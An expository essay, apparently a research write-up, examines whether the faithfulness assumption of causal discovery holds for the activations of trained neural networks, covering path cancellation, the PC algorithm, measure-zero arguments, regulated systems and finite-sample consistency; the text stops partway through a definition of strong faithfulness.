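# Does the faithfulness assumption justify causal discovery on the activations of trained neural networks?

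## Causal graphs, faithfulness and neural network activations

Causal discovery infers cause and effect from data, usually observational data. Many of its algorithms rule out a direct influence between two variables if they are statistically independent. This step is sound only under the faithfulness assumption, which is roughly that no independence arises by accident. Some researchers now apply causal discovery to neural networks, using as variables the network's activations, which are the values its units or features take on a given input. The standard defence of faithfulness is that such accidents are improbable. This defence may not apply to trained networks, because training does not set their parameters at random.

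### Graphs and structural equations

A causal graph has variables as its nodes and direct causal influences as its arrows. The usual kind is a directed acyclic graph, or DAG, in which following the arrows never leads back to the starting node. In *Are Bayesian networks typically faithful?*, Boeken, Forré and Mooij (2026) give the example of opening a window in a heated room. This lets in cold air, which lowers the room's temperature. It also prompts the thermostat to turn up the heating, which raises the temperature. The graph has arrows from window to heating, from heating to temperature, and from window to temperature. Window and heating are the *parents* of temperature, and temperature is a *descendant* of both.

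Structural equations add quantities to the graph by giving each variable one equation, which computes its value from its parents and a noise term standing for everything the graph leaves out. Chernozhukov, Hansen and colleagues (2024), in *Applied Causal Inference Powered by ML and AI*, write this as Xj := fj(parents of Xj, ej), with noise terms that are independent of one another. The sign := marks an assignment, in which the right side produces the left side and not the reverse. An arrow from X to Y is therefore a claim about experiments. If everything else in the graph stays fixed, forcing X to vary makes X and Y vary together, but forcing Y to vary does not (Glymour, Zhang and Spirtes, 2019, *Review of Causal Discovery Methods Based on Graphical Models*).

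### From graph to independence, and back

Two variables are independent when knowing one does not help predict the other. They are conditionally independent given a third when this holds among cases that share the same value of the third. In linear models with Gaussian noise, independence is equivalent to zero correlation, and conditional independence is equivalent to zero partial correlation, which is the correlation that remains after linearly adjusting both variables for the third.

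Whether two variables joined by a path are independent depends on the arrows at the variable between them and on whether we condition on that variable. In a *chain*, such as rain → wet road → skidding, rain and skidding are related, but they are independent among equally wet roads. In a *fork*, one cause has two effects. A child's age affects both shoe size and reading ability, so the two correlate across a school but not among children of the same age. In a *collider*, two causes share an effect, and conditioning on that effect makes otherwise independent causes dependent. For example, burglars and earthquakes are unrelated but can both set off an alarm, so when the alarm is ringing, news of an earthquake makes a burglar less likely.

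The rule of d-separation extends this to graphs of any size. A path between two variables can follow arrows in either direction. A set S of other variables blocks the path if the path contains a non-collider that is in S, or a collider that is not in S and has no descendants in S. If S blocks every path between the two variables, it d-separates them. In the alarm graph, the empty set d-separates burglar from earthquake. In the window graph, no set d-separates window from temperature, because the direct arrow between them is a path with no intermediate variable to condition on.

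Two conditions connect the graph to the data, one in each direction:

- **Causal Markov condition:** if S d-separates A from B in the graph, then A and B are independent given S in the data.
- **Faithfulness:** if A and B are independent given S in the data, then S d-separates A from B in the graph.

The Markov condition can be stated equivalently, and more intuitively, as the condition that each variable is independent of its non-descendants given its parents. For instance, skidding is independent of rain given its parent, the wet road. The condition is a theorem for structural equations with mutually independent noise, so it is doubtful mainly when the noise terms are dependent because the graph omits a common cause.

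No such theorem supports faithfulness. Suppose the thermostat is perfect, and the extra heating exactly offsets the cold air. Then the room's temperature is independent of the window, although two causal paths run from the window to the temperature. This is called *path cancellation*, where causal paths have nonzero effects that sum to zero.

### The PC algorithm, working and failing

Constraint-based causal discovery infers a graph from tests of conditional independence. Its best-known method is the PC algorithm, which Spirtes, Glymour and Scheines describe in *Causation, Prediction, and Search*. PC relies on a consequence of the causal Markov and faithfulness conditions. If both hold, and no unmeasured variable is a common cause of two measured ones, then an arrow joins two variables exactly when they are dependent conditional on every subset of the other variables.

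Suppose X1 and X3 are unrelated causes of X2, so the true graph is X1 → X2 ← X3. PC then goes through these steps.

1. Join every pair of variables with a plain line.
2. Test each pair for independence. X1 and X3 are independent, so the line between them goes.
3. Test the remaining pairs again, given the third variable. X1 and X2 are still dependent given X3, and X2 and X3 are still dependent given X1, so both lines stay.
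4. Add arrowheads. X1 and X3 both touch X2 but not each other, and they were independent without any conditioning on X2. In a chain or a fork they would have been dependent until one conditioned on X2. So X2 is a collider, and both arrows point into it.

PC has recovered the true graph. If the true graph had been a chain, PC would have removed the line between X1 and X3 only in step 3, and it would have left the other two lines without arrowheads, because the chain, its reversal and the fork at X2 all imply the same single independence. In general, PC finds a class of graphs that independence tests cannot distinguish.

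Now take a model that Uhler, Raskutti and colleagues (2013), in *Geometry of the Faithfulness Assumption in Causal Inference*, use to show how the method can go wrong. It has the same shape as the window graph:

X1 = e1

X2 = a12·X1 + e2

X3 = a13·X1 + a23·X2 + e3

The noise terms are independent, each with mean 0 and variance 1. Putting the second equation into the third gives X3 = (a13 + a12·a23)·X1 + a23·e2 + e3, and so

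cov(X1, X3) = a13 + a12·a23.

The first term is the direct effect and the second is the effect through X2. Let a12 = a23 = 1 and a13 = −1. All three arrows are real, the covariance is 1·1 − 1 = 0, and X3 collapses to e2 + e3, with no trace of X1 left in it. With unlimited data, PC would meet these correlations:

| Pair | Given | Correlation | What PC does |
|---|---|---|---|
| X1, X2 | nothing | 0.71 | keeps the line |
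| X2, X3 | nothing | 0.50 | keeps the line |
| X1, X3 | nothing | 0 | deletes the line |
| X1, X2 | X3 | 0.82 | keeps the line |
| X2, X3 | X1 | 0.71 | keeps the line |
| X1, X3 | X2 | −0.58 | never runs this test |

The independence tests give the same results as in the first example, so PC outputs the same graph, X1 → X2 ← X3. It has deleted a real edge, and its orientation rule has then reversed another. The graph implies that overwriting X2 would leave X3 unchanged, but X3 would actually change by the same amount as X2.

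Running the test skipped in the last row of the table would not help much, because the wrong graph fits the data perfectly if the noise is Gaussian. Suppose X3 has variance 2 and is independent of X1, and X2 = X1 + ½·X3 + u, where u has variance ½. The joint distribution is then identical to the true one, so more data cannot distinguish the two graphs. This is why Boeken and colleagues describe faithfulness as untestable for anyone who knows nothing about the graph. But Uhler and colleagues point out that if the order X1, X2, X3 were known in advance, one would only have to check whether each coefficient is zero, without assuming faithfulness.

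PC can also delete a real edge in this model for reasons other than path cancellation. If all three coefficients are 1, PC deletes the edge between X1 and X2 because they are independent given X3. The dependence created by conditioning on their common effect exactly offsets the direct dependence. If a12 = a23 = 1 and a13 = −2, PC deletes the edge between X2 and X3 because they are marginally independent. Here, the influence they share from X1 exactly offsets the effect of X2 on X3.

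### Activations as random variables

A trained network has fixed weights, so unless randomness is added when it runs, each unit takes one value on a given input and varies only across inputs. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) uses v(x) for the activation of node v on input x. Over a thousand inputs, v has a mean, a variance and a correlation with every other node, much as a survey question does over a thousand respondents. The activations form a table with one row per input and one column per node, which is the form of data that the PC algorithm takes.

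Whether two activations are independent always depends on the set of inputs, which the experimenter chooses. In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) studied how GPT-2 small, an early language model from OpenAI, predicts the recipient in sentences such as one where Mary and John go to a store and John gives a drink to someone. They generated the sentences from 15 templates, filling in names, places and objects at random. Different templates would produce different correlations among the same activations, even with every weight unchanged.

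It is also an open question what should count as a node. A transformer, the type of network behind current language models, consists of layers. Each layer has attention heads, which move information between positions in the text, and a block of ordinary neurons. *The Quest for the Right Mediator* (Mueller, Brinkmann and colleagues, 2024) surveys the candidates, from whole layers through heads and single neurons to directions in activation space that mix many neurons. Neurons are already there in the network, while directions often correspond better to something a person can name but take an extra tool to find. This tool is usually a sparse autoencoder, a second network that learns to approximate an activation vector as a combination of a few features from a large dictionary. The approximation leaves some of what the original network computes in an error term that no feature covers. Arora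 and colleagues argue that this extra step is often unnecessary. In Llama 3.1 8B, a model from Meta, they found that about a hundred neurons were enough to control whether a verb agrees with its subject.

Whichever nodes one picks, their local causal structure usually resembles the three-variable model above. A transformer's heads and neuron blocks add their outputs to a running total, the residual stream, which later components take as input. An early head can therefore affect a late neuron both directly and through the components between them. A real network has many such paths that might cancel, compared with two in the example.

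### Why infer a graph of a known machine

Mueller and colleagues treat a network's computation graph as its full causal graph, and Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2023), in *Causal Abstraction*, grant that in an obvious sense we already know all the low-level causal facts about a deep learning model. But the full graph is enormous and dense, and if nearly everything feeds into nearly everything downstream, the list of arrows explains very little. Geiger and colleagues compare the situation to studying the weather or an economy, where understanding comes from a few abstract variables built out of very many small ones. People therefore want to infer a sparse graph whose nodes mean something.

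In *Causal Concept Graphs in LLM Latent Space for Stepwise Reasoning*, Meherab, Mohammad and Feroz (2026) tried to learn a causal graph of a language model's internal features. They wanted to see which features interact during multi-step reasoning, and in what order, to tell real reasoning from shortcuts. They ran GPT-2 Medium on 300 questions from each of three reasoning benchmarks, recorded the activations at layer 12, and trained a sparse autoencoder with 256 features, 13 of which are active on any given input. They then fitted linear structural equations to the 64 most frequently active features, with penalties on the number of arrows and on cycles. This gave one graph per benchmark, each with between 226 and 260 arrows.

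That method scores whole graphs instead of testing independences one by one as PC does, but it also aims to infer causal arrows from a table of activations. The arrows could not have come from the network's wiring, because all 64 features are in the same layer and activations within a layer do not feed into each other. Any causal meaning the arrows have must come from the statistics and the assumptions behind them.

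### A second meaning of "faithfulness"

Interpretability researchers often use the word "faithfulness", mostly to describe a *circuit*, a small part of a network's computation graph that is supposed to account for some behaviour. Wang and colleagues proposed a circuit of 26 attention heads for the Mary-and-John task, containing about 1.1% of all pairs of a head and a text position. They called a circuit faithful if it performs the task as well as the whole model. We call this property *circuit faithfulness* to distinguish it from the assumption about independences.

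To measure it, Arora and colleagues fix every node outside the circuit at its average over a dataset and see how much of the behaviour survives:

circuit faithfulness = (score of circuit − score with all nodes fixed) / (score of full model − score with all nodes fixed)

If the full model scores 4, the circuit 3, and the network with everything fixed 0, the result is 0.75. Other definitions exist. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) measures the divergence between the output probabilities of the model and the circuit, so a perfect circuit scores 0 instead of 1. The choice of measure can change the conclusion. *CircuitKIT* (2026), a software toolkit for finding and evaluating circuits, uses six separate tests, on the grounds that single measures are sensitive to how the rest of the network is disabled and can even reverse the ranking of methods.

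Circuit faithfulness is measured on a proposed explanation, while faithfulness is an assumption about every independence in a distribution. A good circuit faithfulness score is no evidence that the assumption holds. In the cancellation example, suppose X3 is the output and we fix X1 at its average, which is 0. X2 becomes e2, and X3 is still e2 + e3. A circuit that omits X1 therefore reproduces the output on every input and has perfect circuit faithfulness, even though the faithfulness assumption fails and X1 acts on the output along two paths.

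### Typical parameters and selected ones

The usual argument for faithfulness is that unfaithful models are extremely unlikely. In the example, X1 and X3 are independent only if a13 equals −a12·a23 exactly, which has probability zero when the coefficients are drawn at random from a continuous range. Chernozhukov and colleagues describe the argument in terms of a distribution that is drawn from a continuum of possibilities, where the unfaithful ones have measure zero, meaning they take up no volume.

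But someone tuned the thermostat so that the room's temperature would not depend on the window, so its settings were not drawn at random. *When to expect violations of causal faithfulness and why it matters* (2013) raises the same worry about living things, arguing that the mechanisms that maintain equilibrium in complex evolved systems are highly likely to violate faithfulness. Weinberger (2023), in *Homeostasis and the Faithless Foundations of Causal Inference*, agrees that the traditional defences of faithfulness do not carry over to self-regulating systems and expects violations to be widespread in them. The paper also argues that these violations differ from path cancellation and need not prevent causal inference.

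A trained network seems similar to the thermostat. Training starts from random weights and repeatedly adjusts them to lower the error on a task. If the influence of X1 on X3 raises the error, training can remove it by shrinking a13 and a12·a23 separately to zero or by making them cancel, and the training error is the same either way. The defence of faithfulness concerns typical parameters, so it may not hold for parameters selected by training.

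## What the measure-zero argument proves and which premises it needs

The claim that unfaithful models are extremely unlikely goes back to two theorems. Spirtes, Glymour and Scheines published one in 1993, for linear models with Gaussian noise. Such a model has one coefficient for each arrow and one noise variance for each variable. The three-variable model above therefore has six parameters if its noise variances can differ from 1, and each choice of parameters is a point in six-dimensional space. They proved that, for any directed acyclic graph, the set of points that give a distribution unfaithful to the graph has Lebesgue measure zero. Lebesgue measure generalizes length, area and volume to any number of dimensions.

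Meek proved the same for variables with finitely many values in *Strong completeness and faithfulness in Bayesian networks* (2013, first published in 1995). Here the parameters are the entries of probability tables. If window, heating and temperature can each take two values, the window graph needs seven numbers: one for how often the window is open, two for how often the heating is high, and four for how often the room is warm. A property is *generic* if it holds everywhere outside a set of measure zero, so faithfulness is generic in both kinds of model.

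These results are about volume, and drawing conclusions about probability from them requires a further premise about where the parameters came from. Most of the philosophical dispute is about that premise.

### Why unfaithful parameters take up no volume

The proof turns each possible violation into an equation. In the window graph, arrows join all three pairs of variables, so d-separation implies no independences, and any independence in the data is a violation. There are six candidates. With all noise variances equal to 1, each holds exactly when a polynomial in the coefficients is zero:

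| Independence | Holds exactly when |
|---|---|
| X1 and X2 | a12 = 0 |
| X1 and X3 | a13 + a12·a23 = 0 |
| X2 and X3 | a23 + a12·a13 + a12²·a23 = 0 |
| X1 and X2, given X3 | a12 − a13·a23 = 0 |
| X1 and X3, given X2 | a13 = 0 |
| X2 and X3, given X1 | a23 = 0 |

Each equation describes a surface in the three-dimensional space of coefficients. Three of the surfaces are planes, on each of which one arrow's coefficient is zero. The others are curved and correspond to the three ways, described earlier, in which PC deleted a real edge. The proof for graphs of any size has four steps.

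1. Write the independence as polynomial equations. In a linear Gaussian model, a partial correlation is zero exactly when a polynomial in the parameters is zero. For discrete variables, A and B are independent given C when P(a, b, c)·P(c) = P(a, c)·P(b, c) for all values a, b and c. Each of these probabilities is a sum of products of table entries, so moving everything to one side leaves a polynomial.
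2. Show that the polynomial is not zero everywhere. A single parameter setting with a dependence is enough. For X1 and X3, setting all three coefficients to 1 gives 2. For an arbitrary graph, Meek strips away every arrow except those on one open path between A and B and, for each collider on that path, one chain of arrows leading down to the conditioning set. Every remaining arrow then gets a real dependence, and Meek shows link by link that the dependence carries through from A to B.
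3. Show that such a polynomial is zero only on a set without volume. A polynomial in one variable has finitely many roots unless it is zero throughout, and finitely many points have no length. With several variables, fix all but one, and the same holds along almost every line. The lines on which the polynomial is zero throughout are themselves exceptional, by the same argument with one variable fewer.
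4. Add up the violations. A finite graph allows only finitely many independence statements, and finitely many sets without volume have no volume together.

A small change in one probability can remove a violation of faithfulness. Suppose the heating is high 20% of the time when the window is closed and 80% of the time when it is open. With the window closed, the room is warm with probability 0.5 on low heating and 0.9 on high. With the window open, these probabilities are 0.1 and 0.7. The overall chance of a warm room is then 0.8 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.58 with the window closed, and 0.2 × 0.1 + 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.58 with it open. If the 0.7 were 0.71, the second figure would be 0.588, and the room's warmth would no longer be independent of the window.

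The theorem also implies that every graph has a faithful distribution, because the whole parameter space has volume and the unfaithful part has none. Meek thought the question of whether such distributions exist came before any question of likelihood. Boeken and colleagues point out that the link-by-link step in Meek's original proof relied on a rule that does not hold for all distributions of yes/no variables. Meek supplied a correct proof in 1998.

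### Other families of models

For models that are neither linear Gaussian nor discrete, the measure-zero result was long only folklore. The September 2026 version of the paper by Boeken and colleagues proves it for many of these models. The unfaithful parameters have measure zero under three main conditions: the parameter space is open and connected (it has no edges and is in one piece), the probability density of every subset of the variables depends analytically on the parameters, and at least one parameter value is faithful.

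A function is analytic if, near every point, a convergent power series gives its value. Polynomials, exponentials and sines are all analytic. The proof relies on the fact that an analytic function on a connected space cannot be zero throughout a small region unless it is zero everywhere. The function max(0, θ), which is not analytic, is zero for every negative θ and positive for every positive θ. If the strength of a dependence varied with a parameter in that way, half of the parameter values would violate faithfulness, and one could not call the violations accidental. The space must be connected because, on a space in two pieces, an analytic function could be zero on one piece and not on the other.

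Boeken and colleagues then show that a large class of models satisfies the analytic requirement. In these models, each variable follows an exponential-family distribution given its parents, such as the normal, the exponential or the multinomial. The joint distribution must also belong to an exponential family, which the first condition does not guarantee. For example, if X is exponential and Y given X = x has a gamma distribution with shape θ·x, the joint distribution does not belong to an exponential family. The results also extend to graphs with unmeasured variables, where faithfulness is required only among the measured ones.

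The requirement that at least one parameter value be faithful is easy to overlook, because Meek and Spirtes et al. proved that it holds in their models. The general theorem assumes it, so one has to check it for each family. One way is to find, for each pair of variables that the graph leaves connected, a parameter value that makes them dependent. The value can differ from pair to pair. But if even one such pair is independent at every parameter value, no value is faithful and the theorem does not apply.

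### Two meanings of "typical"

The space of all distributions that fit a graph, with no restriction on their form, has infinitely many dimensions and no standard notion of volume. Boeken and colleagues therefore use a topological notion of typicality. They show that the set of faithful distributions is *open*, meaning that a faithful distribution stays faithful under any sufficiently small change, and *dense*, meaning that any unfaithful distribution becomes faithful under some arbitrarily small change. They measure the size of a change by total variation, the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions assign to the same event.

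The set of faithful distributions is open because conditional independence is preserved under limits in total variation, as Lauritzen showed in 2024. If unfaithful distributions could come arbitrarily close to a faithful one, the faithful one would have to share one of their extra independences. To show that the set is also dense, Boeken and colleagues take an unfaithful distribution and mix a little of another distribution, which has the missing dependence, into each of its conditional distributions. A polynomial in λ, the share of the second distribution, determines the dependence in the mixture. The dependence can vanish at particular values of λ (they give an example where two dependent distributions mix to an independent one at λ = ½), but not at every small value.

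A set can be open and dense and still miss half the volume, so "open and dense" does not imply "almost everything". Boeken and colleagues cite the Smith–Volterra–Cantor set. This is what remains of the interval from 0 to 1 after removing the middle quarter, then a piece of length 1/16 from the middle of each of the two remaining intervals, then a piece of length 1/64 from the middle of each of the four that are left, and so on. The removed pieces have total length 1/4 + 1/8 + 1/16 + … = 1/2. The remaining set contains no interval, so its complement is open and dense. Yet a number drawn uniformly from the original interval lands in the remaining set half the time. The topological and measure-based notions of size can disagree to any degree, since the real line can be split into one set that is small in the topological sense and another that has measure zero.

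The topological result also depends on what counts as a small change. Under the weaker notion of closeness that statisticians use for convergence in distribution, and with a continuous conditioning variable, every distribution has conditionally independent ones arbitrarily close to it. So for distributions of unrestricted form, we cannot use the new theorem to say how probable a violation is. The theorem does support the conclusion that, with some smoothness conditions on the densities, the PC algorithm converges to the right answer on an open and dense set of models as data accumulate. For the analytic families, faithfulness is typical in both the topological and the probabilistic sense, and the probabilistic argument has to be made for those families.

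### The argument in premises

With the theorems in hand, the usual defence of faithfulness comes to this:

P1. The variables have densities that depend analytically on the parameters, over an open and connected parameter space.

P2. At least one parameter value is faithful to the graph.

P3. The actual parameters were drawn from a probability distribution that itself has a density.

Conclusion: the system is faithful to its graph with probability one.

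The argument is valid. P1 and P2 imply that the set of unfaithful parameters has zero volume, and a distribution with a density assigns zero probability to such a set. P1 and P2 are doubtful for neural networks, because activations are deterministic functions of the input. Most of the published objections are to P3.

The conclusion is also narrow, since it rules out only exact independence. Meek remarks that the interesting problems for learning from data concern near violations of faithfulness. Excluding those too requires an assumption like strong faithfulness, under which every dependence the graph allows exceeds some threshold λ (Zhang and Spirtes, 2012, *Strong Faithfulness and Uniform Consistency in Causal Inference*).

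Another difficulty is that the argument fixes the graph before drawing the parameters. A missing arrow is equivalent to an arrow with coefficient zero, and in the table above a zero coefficient is as much a measure-zero event as a cancellation. Someone who drew all the coefficients of a fully connected graph from a density would have to conclude that no two variables are ever independent, and PC would have nothing to find. The defence therefore needs a reason for some coefficients to be exactly zero while the others vary freely. In many sciences, the reason is that no mechanism connects the two variables. In a neural network, the wiring gives such a reason for some pairs, such as two units in the same layer, neither of which feeds into the other. But between connected layers nearly every weight is nonzero. If P3 held there without exception, we would expect a dense graph with few independences,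 close to the graph that people were hoping to simplify.

### What P3 requires

Weinberger (2017), in *Faithfulness, Coordination and Causal Coincidences*, explains the step from volume to probability with a dartboard. We need to know very little about the thrower to conclude that an infinitely thin dart has no chance of hitting a given infinitely thin line. We do need to know something, because a thrower with perfect aim will hit the line every time.

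The thermostat shows what the assumption about the thrower excludes. Let a13 be the effect of the window on the temperature through cold air, a23 the effect of the heating on the temperature, and a12 the response of the heating to the window. Suppose an installer measures a13 and a23 in each of a thousand houses and sets a12 to −a13/a23. The houses differ, so each coefficient can vary smoothly and have a density on its own. But every house lies on the surface a13 + a12·a23 = 0, which has no volume, so the three coefficients have no joint density. Steel's version of the requirement, which Weinberger quotes, is that each parameter must vary continuously both on its own and conditional on any of the others. Here, a12 has only one possible value once a13 and a23 are known.

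P3 does not, however, require all parameter values to be equally likely. *When to expect violations of causal faithfulness and why it matters*, by Andersen, attributes that assumption to the proof and objects that in evolved systems the values cluster around the balanced ones. Clustering alone makes near violations common but leaves the conclusion true. For example, if a13 follows a normal distribution centred on −a12·a23 with a standard deviation of 0.001, the sum of the two paths will be within 0.002 of zero about 95% of the time, but exactly zero with probability zero. Selection violates P3 only if it puts positive probability on the surface where the paths cancel exactly.

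It is also unclear at first what a probability over parameters means. Weinberger points out that the parameters of a causal model do not vary within a population, because the joint distribution of the variables fixes them. Calling a cancellation improbable therefore assumes a larger model in which some further variable determines the parameter. The larger population is hard to specify for an economy or a species, but it is fairly concrete for a neural network, because the initial weights come from a random number generator and one can repeat the training with other seeds. The initial weights satisfy P3 by construction, but how training changes their density is an open question.

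### Systems selected for cancellation

According to Weinberger, Cartwright in 1999 and Hoover in 2001 both argued that failures of faithfulness are probable when a policymaker is trying to cause them. Steel's example is a city that improves its roads. People drive faster on them, which would raise the number of deaths, so the city hires more police to enforce the speed limit. Because its budget is tight, it hires just enough police to cancel the increase. Road quality then affects deaths along two paths, but deaths are independent of road quality because the two effects cancel.

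Andersen extends the objection to systems that nobody designed. Rational numbers have measure zero among the real numbers, yet people encounter them all the time because they don't draw numbers at random from the number line. Andersen's main biological case is a group of sea slugs that live in estuaries, where salinity changes with the tides and seasons. Two ion pumps in their muscle cells together keep the internal concentration steady, and in extreme conditions the slugs also seal their mantle against the water. External salinity affects the cell in several ways, but over the range the slugs normally encounter, internal and external salinity are independent. Even if all pump settings were once equally likely, slugs with badly matched pumps would have died, leaving those with matched pumps heavily overrepresented. The same argument could be made about gene regulation, which holds the level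 of a gene's product steady against disturbances.

Faithfulness can fail without any tuning. Weinberger retells a case from McDermott in which a dog bites off a terrorist's right thumb, so the terrorist presses the detonator with the left hand instead. The bite changes which hand presses, and pressing causes the explosion, but the bite makes no difference to whether the bomb goes off. In a discrete model, this requires the probability of an explosion to be the same for either hand. That equality has measure zero among all possible probability tables, but it is what one would expect of a detonator. There is only one causal path, so the independence doesn't come from paths cancelling. I would be wary of any argument that implies such an ordinary fact has probability zero.

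In defence of faithfulness, Steel (2006) argues in *Homogeneity, selection, and the faithfulness condition* that selection makes violations probable only when a further condition, homogeneity, also holds, and that this condition is usually absent where people apply causal discovery. Weinberger answers that the critics' counterexamples leave variables out of the graph. If a planner matched the number of police to the quality of the roads, the planner's decision is a common cause, and standard modelling rules already require the graph to include it. If only balanced slugs survived, natural selection has conditioned on survival, a common effect that also belongs in the graph. In the enlarged model, faithfulness holds as long as some values of the added variables leave the paths unbalanced.

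That is a good defence of faithfulness as a principle, but it is little help to someone analysing activations from a single trained network. For a network, the added variable would be something like the training step or the random seed. X1 and X3 might well be dependent across many checkpoints, but a single trained network holds the added variable at one value. If the paths cancel at that value, PC will still delete the edge.

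### Regulators that work by feedback

In the window graph, the thermostat responds to the window directly. Real thermostats sense only the temperature, and Kennaway (2015), in *When causation does not imply correlation*, shows that they violate faithfulness in another way. Kennaway's simplest controller has two equations. The output O changes at the rate k·(R − P), and P = O + D. For a thermostat, P is the room's temperature, R the temperature setting, O the heating, and D everything else that acts on the temperature, such as the window. Kennaway simulated 1,000 seconds with k = 100, a constant R of zero, and a D that drifted at random on a time scale of one second:

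| Pair | Causal connection | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| O, P | direct, in both directions | 0.002 |
| D, P | direct | 0.043 |
| D, O | only through P | −0.999 |

The correlations are close to zero between variables with a direct causal connection and almost perfect between variables without one. Kennaway treats correlations below about 0.05 as indistinguishable from zero in these runs, and stresses that more data or different parameters would not change the pattern.

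The two small correlations have different explanations. The heating O is proportional to the running total of the temperature error P, so P is proportional to the rate of change of O. A bounded quantity has no long-run correlation with its own rate of change, so the correlation between O and P is exactly zero in the long run, whatever the value of k. For D and P, the equation P = O + D gives cov(P, D) = cov(P, P − O) = var(P), so their correlation is the standard deviation of P divided by that of D. In Kennaway's simulation the standard deviation of the disturbance was 23.2 times that of the error, and 1/23.2 is 0.043, the correlation in the table. An imperfect regulator therefore leaves a real dependence between window and temperature, which shrinks as the regulator improves.

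No setting of k removes the zero between heating and temperature, so P2 fails and drawing k at random would not help. The theorems also assume a graph without cycles, so they do not apply to this system. Boeken and colleagues leave open whether models with cycles are typically faithful. Weinberger's later paper on homeostasis uses the example of the Watt governor, a device that steadies the speed of a steam engine, and bases its case for causal inference in such systems on models at different time scales.

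A network with frozen weights has no such feedback loop within a single pass from input to output. The feedback happened during training, when errors changed the weights. The trained network is closer to the installer's thermostat, which has a fixed response to the window and no temperature sensor. Kennaway doubts that such devices regulate well, because they can't counteract disturbances they don't sense or errors in their built-in model of the surroundings. Cancellation in a frozen network is therefore likely to be approximate, and best on inputs like those it was trained on.

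### Which replies carry over to frozen weights

Pearl defends faithfulness by arguing that cancellations are unstable. Pearl calls a distribution stable if its independences would persist under any other choice of parameters, and a cancellation disappears when one coefficient changes slightly. Andersen replies that the slugs' pumps balance over a range of conditions, and that a regulated system can offset a change in one parameter by changing another.

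Neither side of this exchange applies directly to a network with frozen weights. The weights don't drift, so instability can't expose a cancellation, and nothing restores the balance either. The experimenter can, however, freely vary the inputs, which exposes some violations in the linear model but not others. With a12 = a23 = 1 and a13 = −2, X2 and X3 are uncorrelated if X1 has variance 1, but doubling that variance gives them a covariance of −1. If a13 is −1 instead, cov(X1, X3) is (a13 + a12·a23) times the variance of X1, which is zero for any choice of inputs. So varying the inputs of a linear model can't reveal path cancellation, the main worry. In a nonlinear network, the effect of one unit on another depends on the input, so a balance that holds on one dataset may fail on another.

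The experimenter could also add a little random noise to the weights. This makes P3 true, and if P1 and P2 also hold, the altered network is faithful with probability one. But the gain is small. Moving a13 from −1 to −0.99 gives X1 and X3 a correlation of about 0.007, and the experimenter would need about 80,000 independent inputs for that correlation to be two standard errors from zero.

Another reply is that real regulators are imperfect, so faithfulness strictly holds. Andersen answers that a researcher who does not yet know the graph cannot tell a near violation from an exact one. The mismatch may be smaller than the measurement error. A process that returns to balance within 50 milliseconds will look constantly balanced to an instrument that takes a reading every 500 milliseconds, and a process that oscillates will look constant if the readings are taken at the same frequency. These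 problems are much milder in a network, because a program can record activations to the precision of the computer's arithmetic, on as many inputs as needed, and there is no settling process to miss within one pass. The reply is therefore stronger for networks than for organisms, but it leaves open how small a correlation can be and still count as an arrow in the graph.

Weinberger offers a defence that does not depend on probabilities, arguing that when nobody knows whether a cancellation is likely, there are explanatory and predictive reasons to prefer a model that does not need one. Lin, in *The Hard Problem of Theory Choice*, also tries to justify the standard practice of causal inference without assuming faithfulness, using a new account of how to evaluate methods. Boeken and colleagues cite Lin and Zhang's result that some discovery algorithm converges to the truth on a set of models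 that no other algorithm can match in full and also extend. Such reasons may well justify choosing one method over another when there is nothing else to go on, but they are not evidence that the method succeeds on a particular network. For a network there is usually more to go on, because its weights can be inspected.

On a more modest defence, causal discovery only produces a shortlist of graphs, and experiments then identify the true one. Andersen accepts that this can save a great deal of time, but objects that after a cancellation the true graph is not on the shortlist, so the experiments will give conflicting results. In the running example with a12 = a23 = 1 and a13 = −1, PC infers X1 → X2 ← X3. Overwriting X1 seems to confirm that graph, because X2 changes and X3 does not, but overwriting X2 refutes it, because X3 changes. The chain X1 → X2 → X3 is wrong too, since it implies that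 overwriting X1 would change X3. The model is linear, and raising X1 by one raises X2 by one, which on its own would raise X3 by one. X3 does not change, so X1 must also have a direct effect of −1 on X3. Overwriting X1 while holding X2 fixed reveals this direct effect without relying on linearity, because X3 then changes.

Such an experiment may be impossible in biology or economics. Kennaway notes that even a simple intervention on a regulated variable tends to fail because the regulator counteracts it, and that a candle placed next to a thermostat will cool the rest of the room. In a network, an experimenter can overwrite two activations with a few lines of code, and frozen weights cannot adjust in response. Of all the replies, the appeal to experiments therefore applies best to networks, provided that the experimenter also tests pairs that the statistics suggest are unconnected.

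## Near-cancellations and finite samples

PC can still make mistakes on a faithful model if a near-cancellation leaves a correlation too small to detect in the sample. In the running example with a12 = a23 = 1, setting a13 to −0.9999 gives X1 and X3 a correlation of 0.00007, while chance alone produces correlations of around 0.001 in a million samples, so PC will usually delete the edge between X1 and X3. With a trillion samples PC would keep the edge, but it would make the same mistake if a13 were −0.9999999.

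### No sample size is safe in advance

A test is *pointwise consistent* if, for each model, its error probability goes to zero as the sample grows. It is *uniformly consistent* if a single sample size can make the error probability small for all models at once, leaving aside effects below some chosen size. Researchers need uniform consistency to decide in advance how much data to collect, because with only pointwise consistency, the sample size they need depends on the model they are trying to find.

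*Uniform consistency in causal inference* (Robins, Scheines and colleagues, 2003) proves for several standard examples that the causal Markov and faithfulness conditions give pointwise but not uniform consistency when the variables may have hidden common causes, and also when their time order is unknown. In one example, smoking raises a measure of disease by 0.72, while a hidden common cause raises smoking by 0.9 and lowers disease by 0.8. Smoking and disease are then uncorrelated, because 0.72 − 0.9 × 0.8 = 0. Faithfulness excludes this model but allows models close to it. For every sample size, there is a faithful model with a large causal effect whose data look just like data from a model with no effect. The proof makes no assumption about the form of the test, so it also covers Bayesian tests and methods that score whole graphs.

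Uniformly consistent tests exist for randomised experiments, so the theorem does not extend to them. Such tests also exist for observational data if we know the order of the variables and measure every common cause. If the common causes are continuous, as activations are, we must also assume that the relationships are smooth enough.

Robins and colleagues accept the Bayesian argument that, under a fixed smooth prior over the parameters, the worst cases become less probable as the sample grows, and the method converges. But if the prior puts enough probability near unfaithful models, relative to the sample size, the Bayesian test is inconclusive. For a neural network, the relevant prior is the distribution of weights that training produces, which may be concentrated near cancellations.

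### Strong faithfulness

Zhang and Spirtes restore uniform consistency by assuming more. A Gaussian distribution is λ-strong-faithful to a graph if, for all variables a and b and every set C of other variables,

C fails to d-separate a from b exactly when |partial correlation of a and b given C| > λ.

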